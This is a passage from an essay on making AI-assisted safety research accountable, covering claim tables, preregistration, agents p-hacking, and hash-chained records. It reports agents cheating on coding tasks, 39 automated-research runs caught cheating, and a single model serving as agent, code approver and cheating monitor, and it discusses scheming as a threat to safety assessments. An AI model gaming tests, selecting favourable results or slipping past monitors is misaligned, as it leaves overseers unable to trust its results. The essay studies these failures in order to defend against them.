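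Miller conflates two checks. Any author can find out whether a cited paper exists, even if it is in a language they can't read, and the ban is aimed at references to papers that don't exist. Whether a paper supports the claim is harder to establish, and an author may have to trust a colleague on that. Kovanovic is more persuasive about large teams, since a hundred authors checking the same references would waste a great deal of time. One of them could do it, perhaps with the software he recommends, and the others could ask to see the result.

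Enforcement may be the bigger problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, accepts the aim of arXiv's ban but doubts that arXiv can judge thousands of cases a year and deal with the appeals. He argues that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv pursues only a few cases. Anna Abalkina, who also studies research integrity, welcomed the ban because research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She expects it to affect mainly paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers.

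Richardson takes the figure of thousands from a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, and a rough calculation gives a number of the same order. An audit in *The Lancet*, summarised by The Next Web, found that one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 contained at least one invented reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the biomedical rate, about 150 would contain an invented reference, or roughly 1,800 a year. The true rate in computer science may be quite different. arXiv now limits each author to two new submissions a month, and its moderators were already struggling to keep up when Gault (2026) reported on the limit.

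The ban sets a very low standard for a safety paper. The hypothetical study could meet it even though a script miscounted the labels, because that error would leave no chatbot remarks in the text and every reference could be real.

### Shared or divided responsibility

When every author answers for the whole paper, someone is responsible for every claim, and a senior researcher cannot take credit for a result and then blame a student for the error behind it. But people then sign for work they cannot judge. A specialist in human surveys may be unable to tell whether a training program is correct, so their signature gives readers no more reason to trust it.

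The alternative is to divide responsibility by contribution. Many journals print a list of what each author did, often using CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles such as software and formal analysis, so readers know whom to ask about each part of the work. But when an agent wrote the code, the author credited with "software" may have done little more than type the instructions. It makes more sense to assign each claim to the person who checked it, or who could check it if a reader raised a doubt.

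Dividing responsibility between authors can leave some problems with nobody responsible for them. Suppose that Author A of the invented study answers for the code and Author B for the judge's accuracy, and some of the judge's replies break off before giving a label. Author A may regard these as a problem with the judge, while Author B checks only the replies that have labels. Both have done their own part properly, but neither has dealt with the incomplete replies, which could account for the whole result.

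The ICMJE holds each author accountable for the whole work and also expects each to be able to identify which co-author is responsible for each part. A claim table puts this into practice by naming one person who answers for each claim, while all the authors answer together for the table's completeness and for how the claims fit together. This gives readers much more information than a general acceptance of responsibility, which most AI-use statements lack.

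### A claim table for the invented study

The table below uses the two authors, the agent (running the model Alder 3) and the judge (Finch 1) from the sample AI-use statement. All of them are invented, as is the citation in the last row.

| Claim | What produced it | Who checked it, and how | What nobody has checked | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers fell from 408 to 252 out of 1,200 | Finch 1's labels, counted by a script that the agent wrote | A read the script; B tested it on 20 judge replies with known labels | The labels from before the training, which supply the 408 | B |
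| Finch 1 mislabels at most 4.9% of the answers from after the training (95% upper bound) | A comparison with labels by A and B | A and B separately labelled 60 random answers and agreed with Finch 1 on all of them | Whether other people would label the answers the same way | B |
| The training code carries out the method described in the paper | The agent | A read every change | No second implementation, and no review from outside the project | A |
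| An earlier paper found that sycophantic answers tend to be longer | B wrote the sentence; a chat model corrected its grammar | A opened the paper and compared the corrected sentence with its results | Whether the earlier result is itself right | B |

The authors first claimed that "the judge is accurate". They narrowed the claim when they filled in its row of the table, because their sample came only from the answers after training and could not rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. Filling in a table is most useful when it changes a claim in this way.

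The first claim depends on the two below it. If a reader shows that Finch 1 missed many sycophantic answers after training, Author B has to correct both the judge's error rate and the size of the fall. If somebody finds that the training program skipped a step, the totals stay correct, but the paper can no longer credit the fall to the method. The authors should record these connections so that when they correct one row, they also check the others.

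A person needs to open each cited source and check that it supports the claim. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools that use language models. Unlike chatbots, these tools almost never invented a reference, but they can still cite real papers for claims that those papers don't support. Even a grammar correction can make a claim too strong if it changes "tend to be" to "are".

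A paper may contain hundreds of claims, and a row for each would be tedious to write and to read. The authors should give a row to each claim in the abstract and to anything that would change those claims if it were wrong. Other citations can share one row that names who checked them.

### When nobody can fully check the work

A competent person with enough time could check every row of that table. But *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some safety research will contain errors that neither people nor AI agents can find. Bowkis and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. At each stage, people and agents work together to gather evidence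 on whether the next, more capable agent is safe.

All this evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents doing the research are assumed not to be scheming, so the argument does not depend on sabotage.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear criteria for success, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack them. People can still judge many fuzzy tasks well, for instance whether a photograph contains a bus. They call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" when human judgement is systematically wrong, and believe that alignment research is full of such tasks. Researchers cannot release a dangerous model and wait to see whether it causes harm, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests, and then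 judge how much they can infer from a good score about behaviour in the world.

If people judge agents' research badly, agents trained on those judgements will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers. The remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Having a second agent check the work may not help much, since it may share the first one's training data and blind spots. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, and later they may use arguments that no person can follow.

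An assessment that combines several papers can be wrong even if each paper is right. Suppose that ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if an agent is not scheming as if it is, and that a reader starts from a 50% probability of scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. After reading them, the reader still gives that theory a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how ten teams could each answer honestly for their own paper while the combined assessment was badly overconfident.

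Other sciences usually recover from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the agents would have to get hard judgements right the first time.

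They see two ways to train agents for this, both with unsolved problems. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge the harder task. The other, scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that are easier for people. Some of these will still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to recombine the smaller judgements when their errors are related.

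Little of this comes from measurements. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures on current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they concede that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody has measured whether AI-produced alignment research contains more errors after human review than human research does. One experiment they propose would help: one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and another would search for them. The comparison with human research is therefore the weaker part of their argument. Their claim that researchers cannot safely test some conclusions against the outcome, whoever reached them, is much harder to dispute.

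### Automated researchers with measurable goals

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that avoid most of this difficulty. Copies of their August 2026 paper carry different titles, and the figures that follow are from the version called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents worked on ten failures that already have public tests: sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, overconfident answers, and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing.

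The agents tried to improve three to five tests for each failure. For every test, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 closes half of the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not win by doing well on one test and making no progress on another. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

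The researchers also had a hidden test for each failure, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on these tests. They used the hidden test scores to pick one of the leading methods, then tried it on larger models and in simulated conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool. Petri was the cleaner test of the chosen method because the hidden tests had been used to select it. In the Petri conversations, the method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

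For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the agents could learn from each attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score probably owes something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, which did about as well as runs where the agents chose their own direction.

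The three human authors can answer for the scores because they fixed the tests in advance, kept some of them from the agents and released their code. They can know that a trained model gave better answers on a hidden test without understanding why the training method works. They acknowledge that they could not have examined all 1,601 methods by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper, and a model compared the paper with the code before training began.

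That safeguard is weaker than a human reader because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and reviewed the runs suspected of cheating, so it could miss the same kind of fault in all three roles. Only one of the 39 runs caught cheating had reached the top three for its failure, and none of the reported methods came from those 39 runs, but nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

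The authors also cannot say that the trained models are safe. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. They did not test whether the improvements persist after further heavy training, and they acknowledge that the methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

A smaller experiment came closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not extend to alignment in general.

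### Ways to make a claim answerable

Authors who cannot check a broad claim can make a narrower one. In the invented study, the two authors can answer for "Finch 1 labelled 21% of the answers to these prompts as sycophantic" even if they are unsure whether the training would work on other models. But a company deciding whether to use the method needs a broader conclusion and will draw one from the paper anyway. The authors know the experiment best, so they should say how far they think the result extends and give that judgement its own row in the claim table.

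A measurable goal lets people answer for a result whose origin they do not fully understand, as the automated researchers' hidden tests did. It helps only as far as the test measures what people care about. If all 1,200 prompts in the invented study asked for opinions on users' essays, the training could stop the model from flattering bad writers but leave it agreeing with false medical beliefs. Chen and colleagues found that improving a single test did not produce a result that generalised, so several different tests are better than one. People still have to choose the tests, and they cannot test for a failure they do not know about.

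Mathematical claims can be checked most reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Readers of those Lean proofs have little need to trust the model or OpenAI. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the text, which is less work than checking the proof but can be difficult. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

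Safety researchers can use formal proofs for parts of their work, for example to show that a program never lets an agent open a certain file. But nobody has defined honesty or scheming formally enough to prove that a language model is honest or is not scheming. An author who writes that a model is not scheming can answer for the experiments and for the reasoning that connects them to this conclusion. The conclusion should have its own row in the claim table, with a note under "Who checked it, and how" that nobody can check it yet.

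## Freezing the protocol before the results exist

A claim table covers published results, but readers also need to know about the ones the authors left out. A coding agent can try dozens of prompts, judges, filters and statistical tests overnight, and the authors may report only the combination that worked. Repeatedly changing an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. People can do this without meaning to mislead anyone, because each change may look like an improvement at the time.

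### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose the training in the invented study has no effect. The agent tries five sets of judge instructions, two judge models and two ways of handling unreadable labels, which makes 20 analyses. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent also trains three versions of the model from different random seeds, there are 60 analyses, and the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 95%.

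Real analyses of the same answers overlap, so the true chance would be lower. Readers who know about all 20 analyses can correct for them by requiring significance at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. They can't make this correction when the paper mentions only one analysis.

The 13-point fall in the invented example is about seven times its sampling error, so 20 attempts would not produce it by chance. But choosing the best of 20 scripts also selects for mistakes. If one script counts unfinished judge replies as good answers, it may show the largest fall, and an agent looking for the best version will keep it.

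*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far ordinary research choices can move a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her index, where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present the result as robust. Some of the spread must come from real differences between models and questions, and Vaccaro offers it as an illustration, not an estimate of how often researchers select results.

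Agents also select results without being told to, as in the InnovationEval case study. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites earlier work, some of it by Shah, which found that automated research systems p-hack without human direction.

Publishing the code is not enough to solve this. Other people can rerun the final version and get the same numbers, but as Vaccaro points out, they will not see the prompts and models that the researchers abandoned. With preregistration, the researchers, who know that history, commit to one version in advance.

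The best evidence that preregistration helps comes from psychology. In a 2015 project that repeated published experiments, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preregistration.

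The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price makes preregistration more necessary. The expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can run, but somebody testing a language model has no such limit.

### The procedure in order

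1. Run a pilot, label it as a pilot, and keep its data out of the main result.
2. Write down the hypotheses, models, prompts, judge, exclusions, sample size, analysis and stopping rule.
3. Compute a hash of the plan and of every file that it depends on.
4. Lodge the plan, or at least its hash, with a third party that records the date.
5. Run the study as written.
6. Record each deviation with its date and reason, and note whether anyone had already seen the results it affects.

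The agent can experiment freely in the pilot, which should use different prompts from the main study because judge instructions tuned on the 1,200 test prompts may work only on those prompts. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) kept separate questions for its pilot and its main collection. Before the pilot, it also froze the rule for deciding which systems would go on to the second stage. Such rules let researchers adapt a study without having a free choice in how they do so. Vaccaro gives the example of a plan to use harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

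A stopping rule is easy to forget when more data takes little effort to collect. If researchers test for significance after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The plan should therefore fix the number of answers and when anyone may look at the totals.

Vaccaro's template covers most of the other choices. The last column of the table below gives examples of what authors could do if they left each choice open.

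| Part of the template | What the authors commit to | What they could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact versions, access dates, temperature, random seeds, limits on length and retries | Switch models after seeing the first results |
| Prompts | The full text, including system messages and examples | Reword until the effect appears |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models they tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses | Present the winner of fifteen attempts as the first |
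| Type of analysis | Which analyses test a hypothesis and which explore | Call a lucky find a prediction |
| Outcome and test | The main measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Report whichever measure improved |
| Judge | Its version, its instructions, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse | Keep the most favourable judge |
| Exclusions | How to treat refused, filtered or malformed answers | Drop the inconvenient ones |
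| Robustness | Every variant that they will test, all of which they must report | Run six models and mention three |
| Sharing | Which outputs, data and code they will release, and where | Withhold the files that would expose a problem |
| Attestation | A declaration that data collection has not begun | Register a finished study |

Thomas and colleagues adapted the eight questions on AsPredicted, a website for short preregistrations, to experiments that use language models. Their version also requires a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many unusable outputs. In their study, they retried each invalid output once and discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

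It also helps to write the conclusions in advance, because authors who have already written "we found no reduction" will find it harder to argue that a failed test did not count. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) prepared the wording of its claim for each possible outcome, including failure. Its first three tests all missed their criteria, and the paper reports them as failures.

### What a hash and a date can prove

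The usual hash for a protocol is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. *Located but Not Releasable* used an older method, MD5. MD5 still catches accidental changes, but it is a poor guard against dishonest authors because people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

A hash of the plan alone does not cover the programs that carry it out. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) keeps a manifest that lists the size and hash of every file that can affect a verdict. The manifest also records the software versions and whether there were any uncommitted changes. Authors should try the hash check themselves before they rely on it. *ContextEcho* (2026) published hashes for 15 preregistration documents, but 6 failed the check because the copies for anonymous review had a placeholder in place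 of the authors' names. Keeping names in a separate file avoids this.

A hash can show that a file's contents haven't changed, but not when the file was written. Somebody could finish an experiment on Monday, then on Tuesday write a plan that predicts the result and compute a valid hash of the plan.

A git history alone doesn't prove that a protocol was written before the results, because git takes each commit's date from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to anything. Each commit's hash depends on the commit before it, so once other people have copied the history, it is hard to change an earlier commit unnoticed. Until then, the author can rebuild the whole history with new dates.

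Some papers are open about the limits of their evidence for when a protocol was frozen. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) explains that its hashes do not prove when the documents were written and that its commit dates come from the author's machine. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists file times for 16 preregistration documents and offers them "as a record, not as proof". For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the freeze time of the third study exists only in a private repository.

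An outside registry adds a date that the authors cannot set. AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free public registry, record when they received a plan and keep that version. Authors who want to keep the plan private at first can delay its publication on OSF. They can also send only the hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. Uploading commits to a site such as GitHub provides some evidence, though it is weaker. The site records when it received the commits but displays the author's dates beside them.

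Even a trustworthy date shows only that the plan existed by then. The researchers might already have run the experiment several times. The attestation in Vaccaro's template makes hiding those runs a lie rather than an omission, but readers still have to take the researchers' word for it. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) goes further, with five public OSF registrations and a log that records each access to the real outcome data before it happens, which helps readers who trust the log. Researchers could also register many plans and publish only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF eventually makes every registration public, which makes such selective publication riskier.

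### Testing on a model that has not been released

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to show that the results could not have existed when the authors made the plan. It has four steps:

1. Settle the whole procedure on current models.
2. Preregister it, together with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the procedure on that model without changing it.

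Researchers cannot tune their prompts to a model that nobody can use yet, and the company's release date is public. The rules for which models are eligible need to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, for example by naming the model families and setting a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. Otherwise the researchers could skip a release that gave a result they didn't want.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which the effect was known to be absent. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or AI. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. On average, the later day had no fewer calories than the earlier one. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least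 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

The researchers then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%, 58% to 84%). Fourteen of the models came out before they registered their own plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that was Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Only one of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20.

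The results are a little less impressive than they look. According to Thomas and colleagues, a test at the 5% level would require 59% in the diary task, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that, so most were too small to be statistically significant. Of all 184 usable results in that task, 24% crossed the 53% line, compared with 27% of results on the next model after a successful hack. Finding a hack on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, as the method intends, but the method could not remove the false positives that come from a loose threshold. In the review task, a hack did give some advantage on the next model, since about 12% of all results crossed the line but 26% did so after a hack.

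The method did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait was about ten days across the four companies. Waiting without a registered plan would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one combination.

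The method will often be unsuitable for safety research. The diary experiment used models as measuring instruments, and the calories were the same whichever model counted them. When the model is the subject, a behaviour may be real in one model and absent from the next, so failing to repeat it does not show that the first result was false. A company that needs to know whether its new model is safe can't find out by testing a later one. Staff at AI companies and outside testers with early access may also be able to use a model long before its release. And a strongly leading prompt may work on every model.

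The invented study could still borrow part of the idea. Its authors would keep Alder 2 as the model under test but commit to using the next eligible judge released. The agent could not then choose judge instructions by seeing which ones made the training look successful with that judge. The authors would still have to check the new judge's labels by hand.

### Three protocols that researchers froze

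The following three studies are preprints that describe their own practice, so readers are relying on the authors for what they froze and when.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked models to work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, he wrote a file with his predictions, the pass criteria, the exact prompts and the judging scripts. He put the file's hash in its own header and marked the commit with a git tag, which gives one version a permanent name. A program recalculates the hash at every commit and rejects the change if the new hash differs from the one in the header.

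Zhang's best rule is never to edit a registered file. If he finds a flaw after running experiments, he creates a new version with its own hash and tag, and results under the new version must flag the deviation, so readers can compare the two versions. He calls the procedure irreversible, which is too strong. An agent that changed a criterion and also updated the hash in the header would pass the automatic check, and only a comparison with the tagged version would reveal the edit. Git also lets a repository's owner move a tag. Neither the hash nor the tag provides a date from an outside source.

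In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested how well agents run a simulated greenhouse for a year. They locked 167 files by hash, along with the prompts, model identities and software environment, and the program would not start if anything had changed. They locked the analysis code before any score existed. They also published salted hashes of the random seeds that generate the test sites. A salt is random text added before hashing. Without it, somebody could try millions of possible seeds until one matched.

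But the lock left out the preregistration documents, and Ding and Feng recorded the documents' hashes only afterwards. Readers would check these documents to see which of the calculations fixed by the locked code were the main tests, so a late change could make a minor result look like the main one. The risk is limited here because the hashes refer to versions in a commit that Ding and Feng say they uploaded before the run.

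SlowLab is more instructive for how Ding and Feng handled an error. After the first part of the run, they discovered that two programs had been receiving the greenhouse settings in the wrong order. One was the conventional optimiser they were comparing with the language models. They fixed the error under a new lock, reran all 192 of the optimiser's campaigns and the 26 affected model campaigns, and published the original and corrected results side by side. The correction raised the optimiser's average score from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. The optimiser beat two of the three language models by a statistically significant margin in the original data, and all three in the corrected data.

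A correction deserves suspicion when it is made after the results are known and strengthens the main finding. In this case, though, the error was a clear programming fault, the prompts stayed the same, and readers can see both sets of numbers. If the lock had prevented any repair, the paper would have had to report results known to be wrong.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one model can convey a concept to another. The paper lists its frozen protocols with the date, hash and outcome of each, including experiments that found nothing, hypotheses that the data did not support, and experiments that the researchers never ran. This addresses selective reporting because readers can count the attempts behind the successes. The researchers were similarly strict about the entry tests for their models, and reported a miss when one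 pair missed a threshold by 0.001.

Some entries in the list, however, refer to a note file where the hash should be, so a reader cannot check them from the paper. Others are labelled as experiments that the researchers ran but do not report in this draft. Listing these experiments is better than omitting them, but an unwelcome result could still remain unreported indefinitely.

### What the agent must not change

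After the freeze, the agent should not be able to edit the plan, the test prompts, the judge's instructions, the script that reads the labels, the exclusion rules or the analysis. It should not change the model versions, add training runs, or alter the known answers that the authors use to test the scripts. It also should not edit or delete raw outputs or entries in the log of runs, since deleting a failed run would hide an attempt.

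Telling the agent not to change the frozen files is weak protection. Researchers can give it read-only access to those files and keep the list of hashes somewhere it cannot write to. A short program can then check the files against the list before each run and stop if any don't match, as SlowLab's program did.

The agent can still do useful work, such as restarting a crashed program or freeing up memory. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026), a finance study, separates such repairs from changes that could affect a result. One stage of the study needed eleven repairs, mostly involving scheduling and machines, and the paper records when each happened relative to the results. If the agent thinks a frozen rule is wrong, it can write a proposal, and a person decides whether to accept it as a deviation.

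Software can also change without anyone choosing to update it. During a trial run for *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the tool that ran the models updated itself from version 1.3.5 to 1.4.0. The researchers discarded the partial run and started again. Coding agents often update automatically too, so a research team should turn off automatic updates before freezing the protocol.

### Room for exploratory work

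Many discoveries in AI safety begin when somebody notices strange behaviour in a transcript. A researcher who had to predict every finding would miss most of these, and a team with only a few days to test a model before its release may feel it has no time to register a protocol.

Preregistration allows exploratory work. Researchers can publish an unexpected result as exploratory, say how they found it, and freeze a protocol for a follow-up. Vaccaro argues that a surprising result is more credible when reported this way than when passed off as a prediction. Some exploratory claims do not need a follow-up. One genuine transcript of a model deceiving its user shows that the model can do this, however many attempts it took. A claim about how often deception happens, or that a training method makes it rarer, is much easier to distort by selecting results.

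Papers can also use honest labels between the two extremes. *The Recall Trap* (2026) registered one comparison before collecting its data but after the study's main effect was known, so it calls the comparison a replication rather than an advance prediction. *Knowing the Store* (2026) makes a similar concession about late additions that reused earlier test items.

Planning the analysis in advance takes time, and authors may have to report it even if they later recognise it as second-best. They can report the better analysis next to it, marked as a later idea. Reviewers could undermine this arrangement by treating analyses labelled "exploratory" as worthless, because authors would then have a reason to avoid the label.

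### A frozen protocol for the invented study

A useful protocol can be short. The researchers in the example study could have filed this one, with its hashes, before the main run. As before, all names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Protocol, version 1, 2 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Alder 2 gives fewer sycophantic answers to our prompts after the training than before it. |
| Pilot | In March, we tried four sets of judge instructions on 100 other prompts and kept the set that agreed best with our own labels. The pilot also showed a fall in sycophancy. |
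| Models | Alder 2, version of 15 January, trained once with random seed 7. The judge is Finch 1, version of 3 November, at temperature 0. |
| Sample | All 1,200 prompts in the frozen file, with one answer to each before the training and one after. |
| Judge | It receives the 2,400 answers in random order, without being told which come from the trained model. |
| Exclusions | None. If a judge reply has no readable label, we ask once more and then count the answer as "no label". If either set has more than 12 of these, A and B label them by hand without knowing which set they belong to. |
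| Analysis | The share of all 1,200 answers that are sycophantic, before minus after, with a 95% interval from resampling the prompts 10,000 times. Anything else is exploratory. |
| Stopping rule | Nobody computes a total until the judge has seen all 2,400 answers. We add no prompts and no training runs. |
| Hand-check | A and B separately label 60 random answers from before the training and 60 from after it. |
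| Conclusion | If the interval excludes zero and the fall is at least 5 points, we will write that the training reduced sycophancy on these prompts. Otherwise, we will write that we did not find a clear reduction of that size. |
| Agent | It may restart crashed programs and must log each restart. It may not edit any file in the manifest. |

Fixing the seed stops the agent from training ten models and keeping the best one, but it also means the study cannot show how much the result varies between training runs. The rule for missing labels would have exposed the 156 unfinished replies in the faulty version of the study, provided the script followed it. Freezing a broken script preserves the fault, so the researchers should run their 20 test replies through the script before freezing it.

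The authors then keep a log of deviations until publication, after which any corrections belong in the published record:

> 9 April. The judge's service stopped after 1,740 answers. The agent restarted it from the next answer. Nobody had seen any totals, and no rule changed.
>
> 24 April. We labelled the 60 answers from after the training but not the 60 from before it, because we ran out of time. We already knew the totals. We therefore have no estimate of the judge's error rate on the earlier answers.

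The restart is harmless. The missing hand-check is more serious because the authors skipped it after seeing a result they liked, and a sceptic may wonder whether they would have found time for it if the result had disappointed them. Without the protocol, readers would not know that the authors had planned to check those labels.

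## Publishing records that can be added to but not altered

In the invented study, the researchers kept a log of deviations until they published. After publication, other people may cite the result, reuse the files or base a decision on them. If the researchers then find a mistake and replace the faulty file without recording the change, anyone who downloaded the old file will get a different result from anyone who downloads the new one, and neither will know why.

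In an append-only record, authors correct a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. Readers can then see what the authors first claimed, what they changed, and why.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a changed entry

Authors could keep such a record in an ordinary text file, but they could also edit the file without anyone noticing. A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on everything that came earlier. The record of the invented study might look like this, with invented hashes shortened from 64 characters to four:

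| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 April: frozen protocol | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 April: the agent restarted the judge | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 24 April: we did not hand-check the labels from before the training | b40a | 19f3 |
| 4 | 18 May: published result, 408 before and 252 after | 19f3 | e2d8 |

Suppose that the authors replace the admission in entry 3 with a claim that they checked both sets of labels. The hash of entry 3 changes to, say, 5a77, but entry 4 still contains 19f3, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The authors can put 5a77 into entry 4, but this changes the hash of entry 4. In a longer chain, they would have to recompute every later entry.

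The owner of the chain can do that in a fraction of a second. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so a chain that nobody else has seen gives no protection against a dishonest owner. If someone else holds a copy of the latest hash, e2d8, readers can detect a rebuilt chain because it will not end in the same hash. The authors can print the hash in the paper, send it to a reviewer or deposit it with an outside service. They need to do this again after adding entries, since the old hash does not cover the new ones.

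### Transparency logs

To connect an old entry in a chain to the latest hash, a checker has to work through every entry in between. Public transparency logs can hold millions of entries from many people, so they arrange the hashes in a tree instead, called a Merkle tree. With four entries, the method is:

1. Hash each entry.
2. Join the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hash the result. Do the same for entries 3 and 4.
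3. Join these two new hashes and hash them. The result is the root, which depends on every entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in a four-entry log, the log's operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 and then with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the published root. Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash, so a log of 1,024 (2^10) entries needs 10 hashes and a log of about a million needs 20. Another short proof can show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, with new entries only at the end.

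The best-known logs of this kind list the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *RFC 9162* specifies how they work. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator cannot supply it, that is evidence of a fault. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to compare the signed roots they have received.

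### Where authors can keep the record

Few authors will want to run a log themselves. The services they can use differ in who may change or delete a file.

A git repository is a hash chain that its owner can rebuild, and the owner can also delete it altogether.

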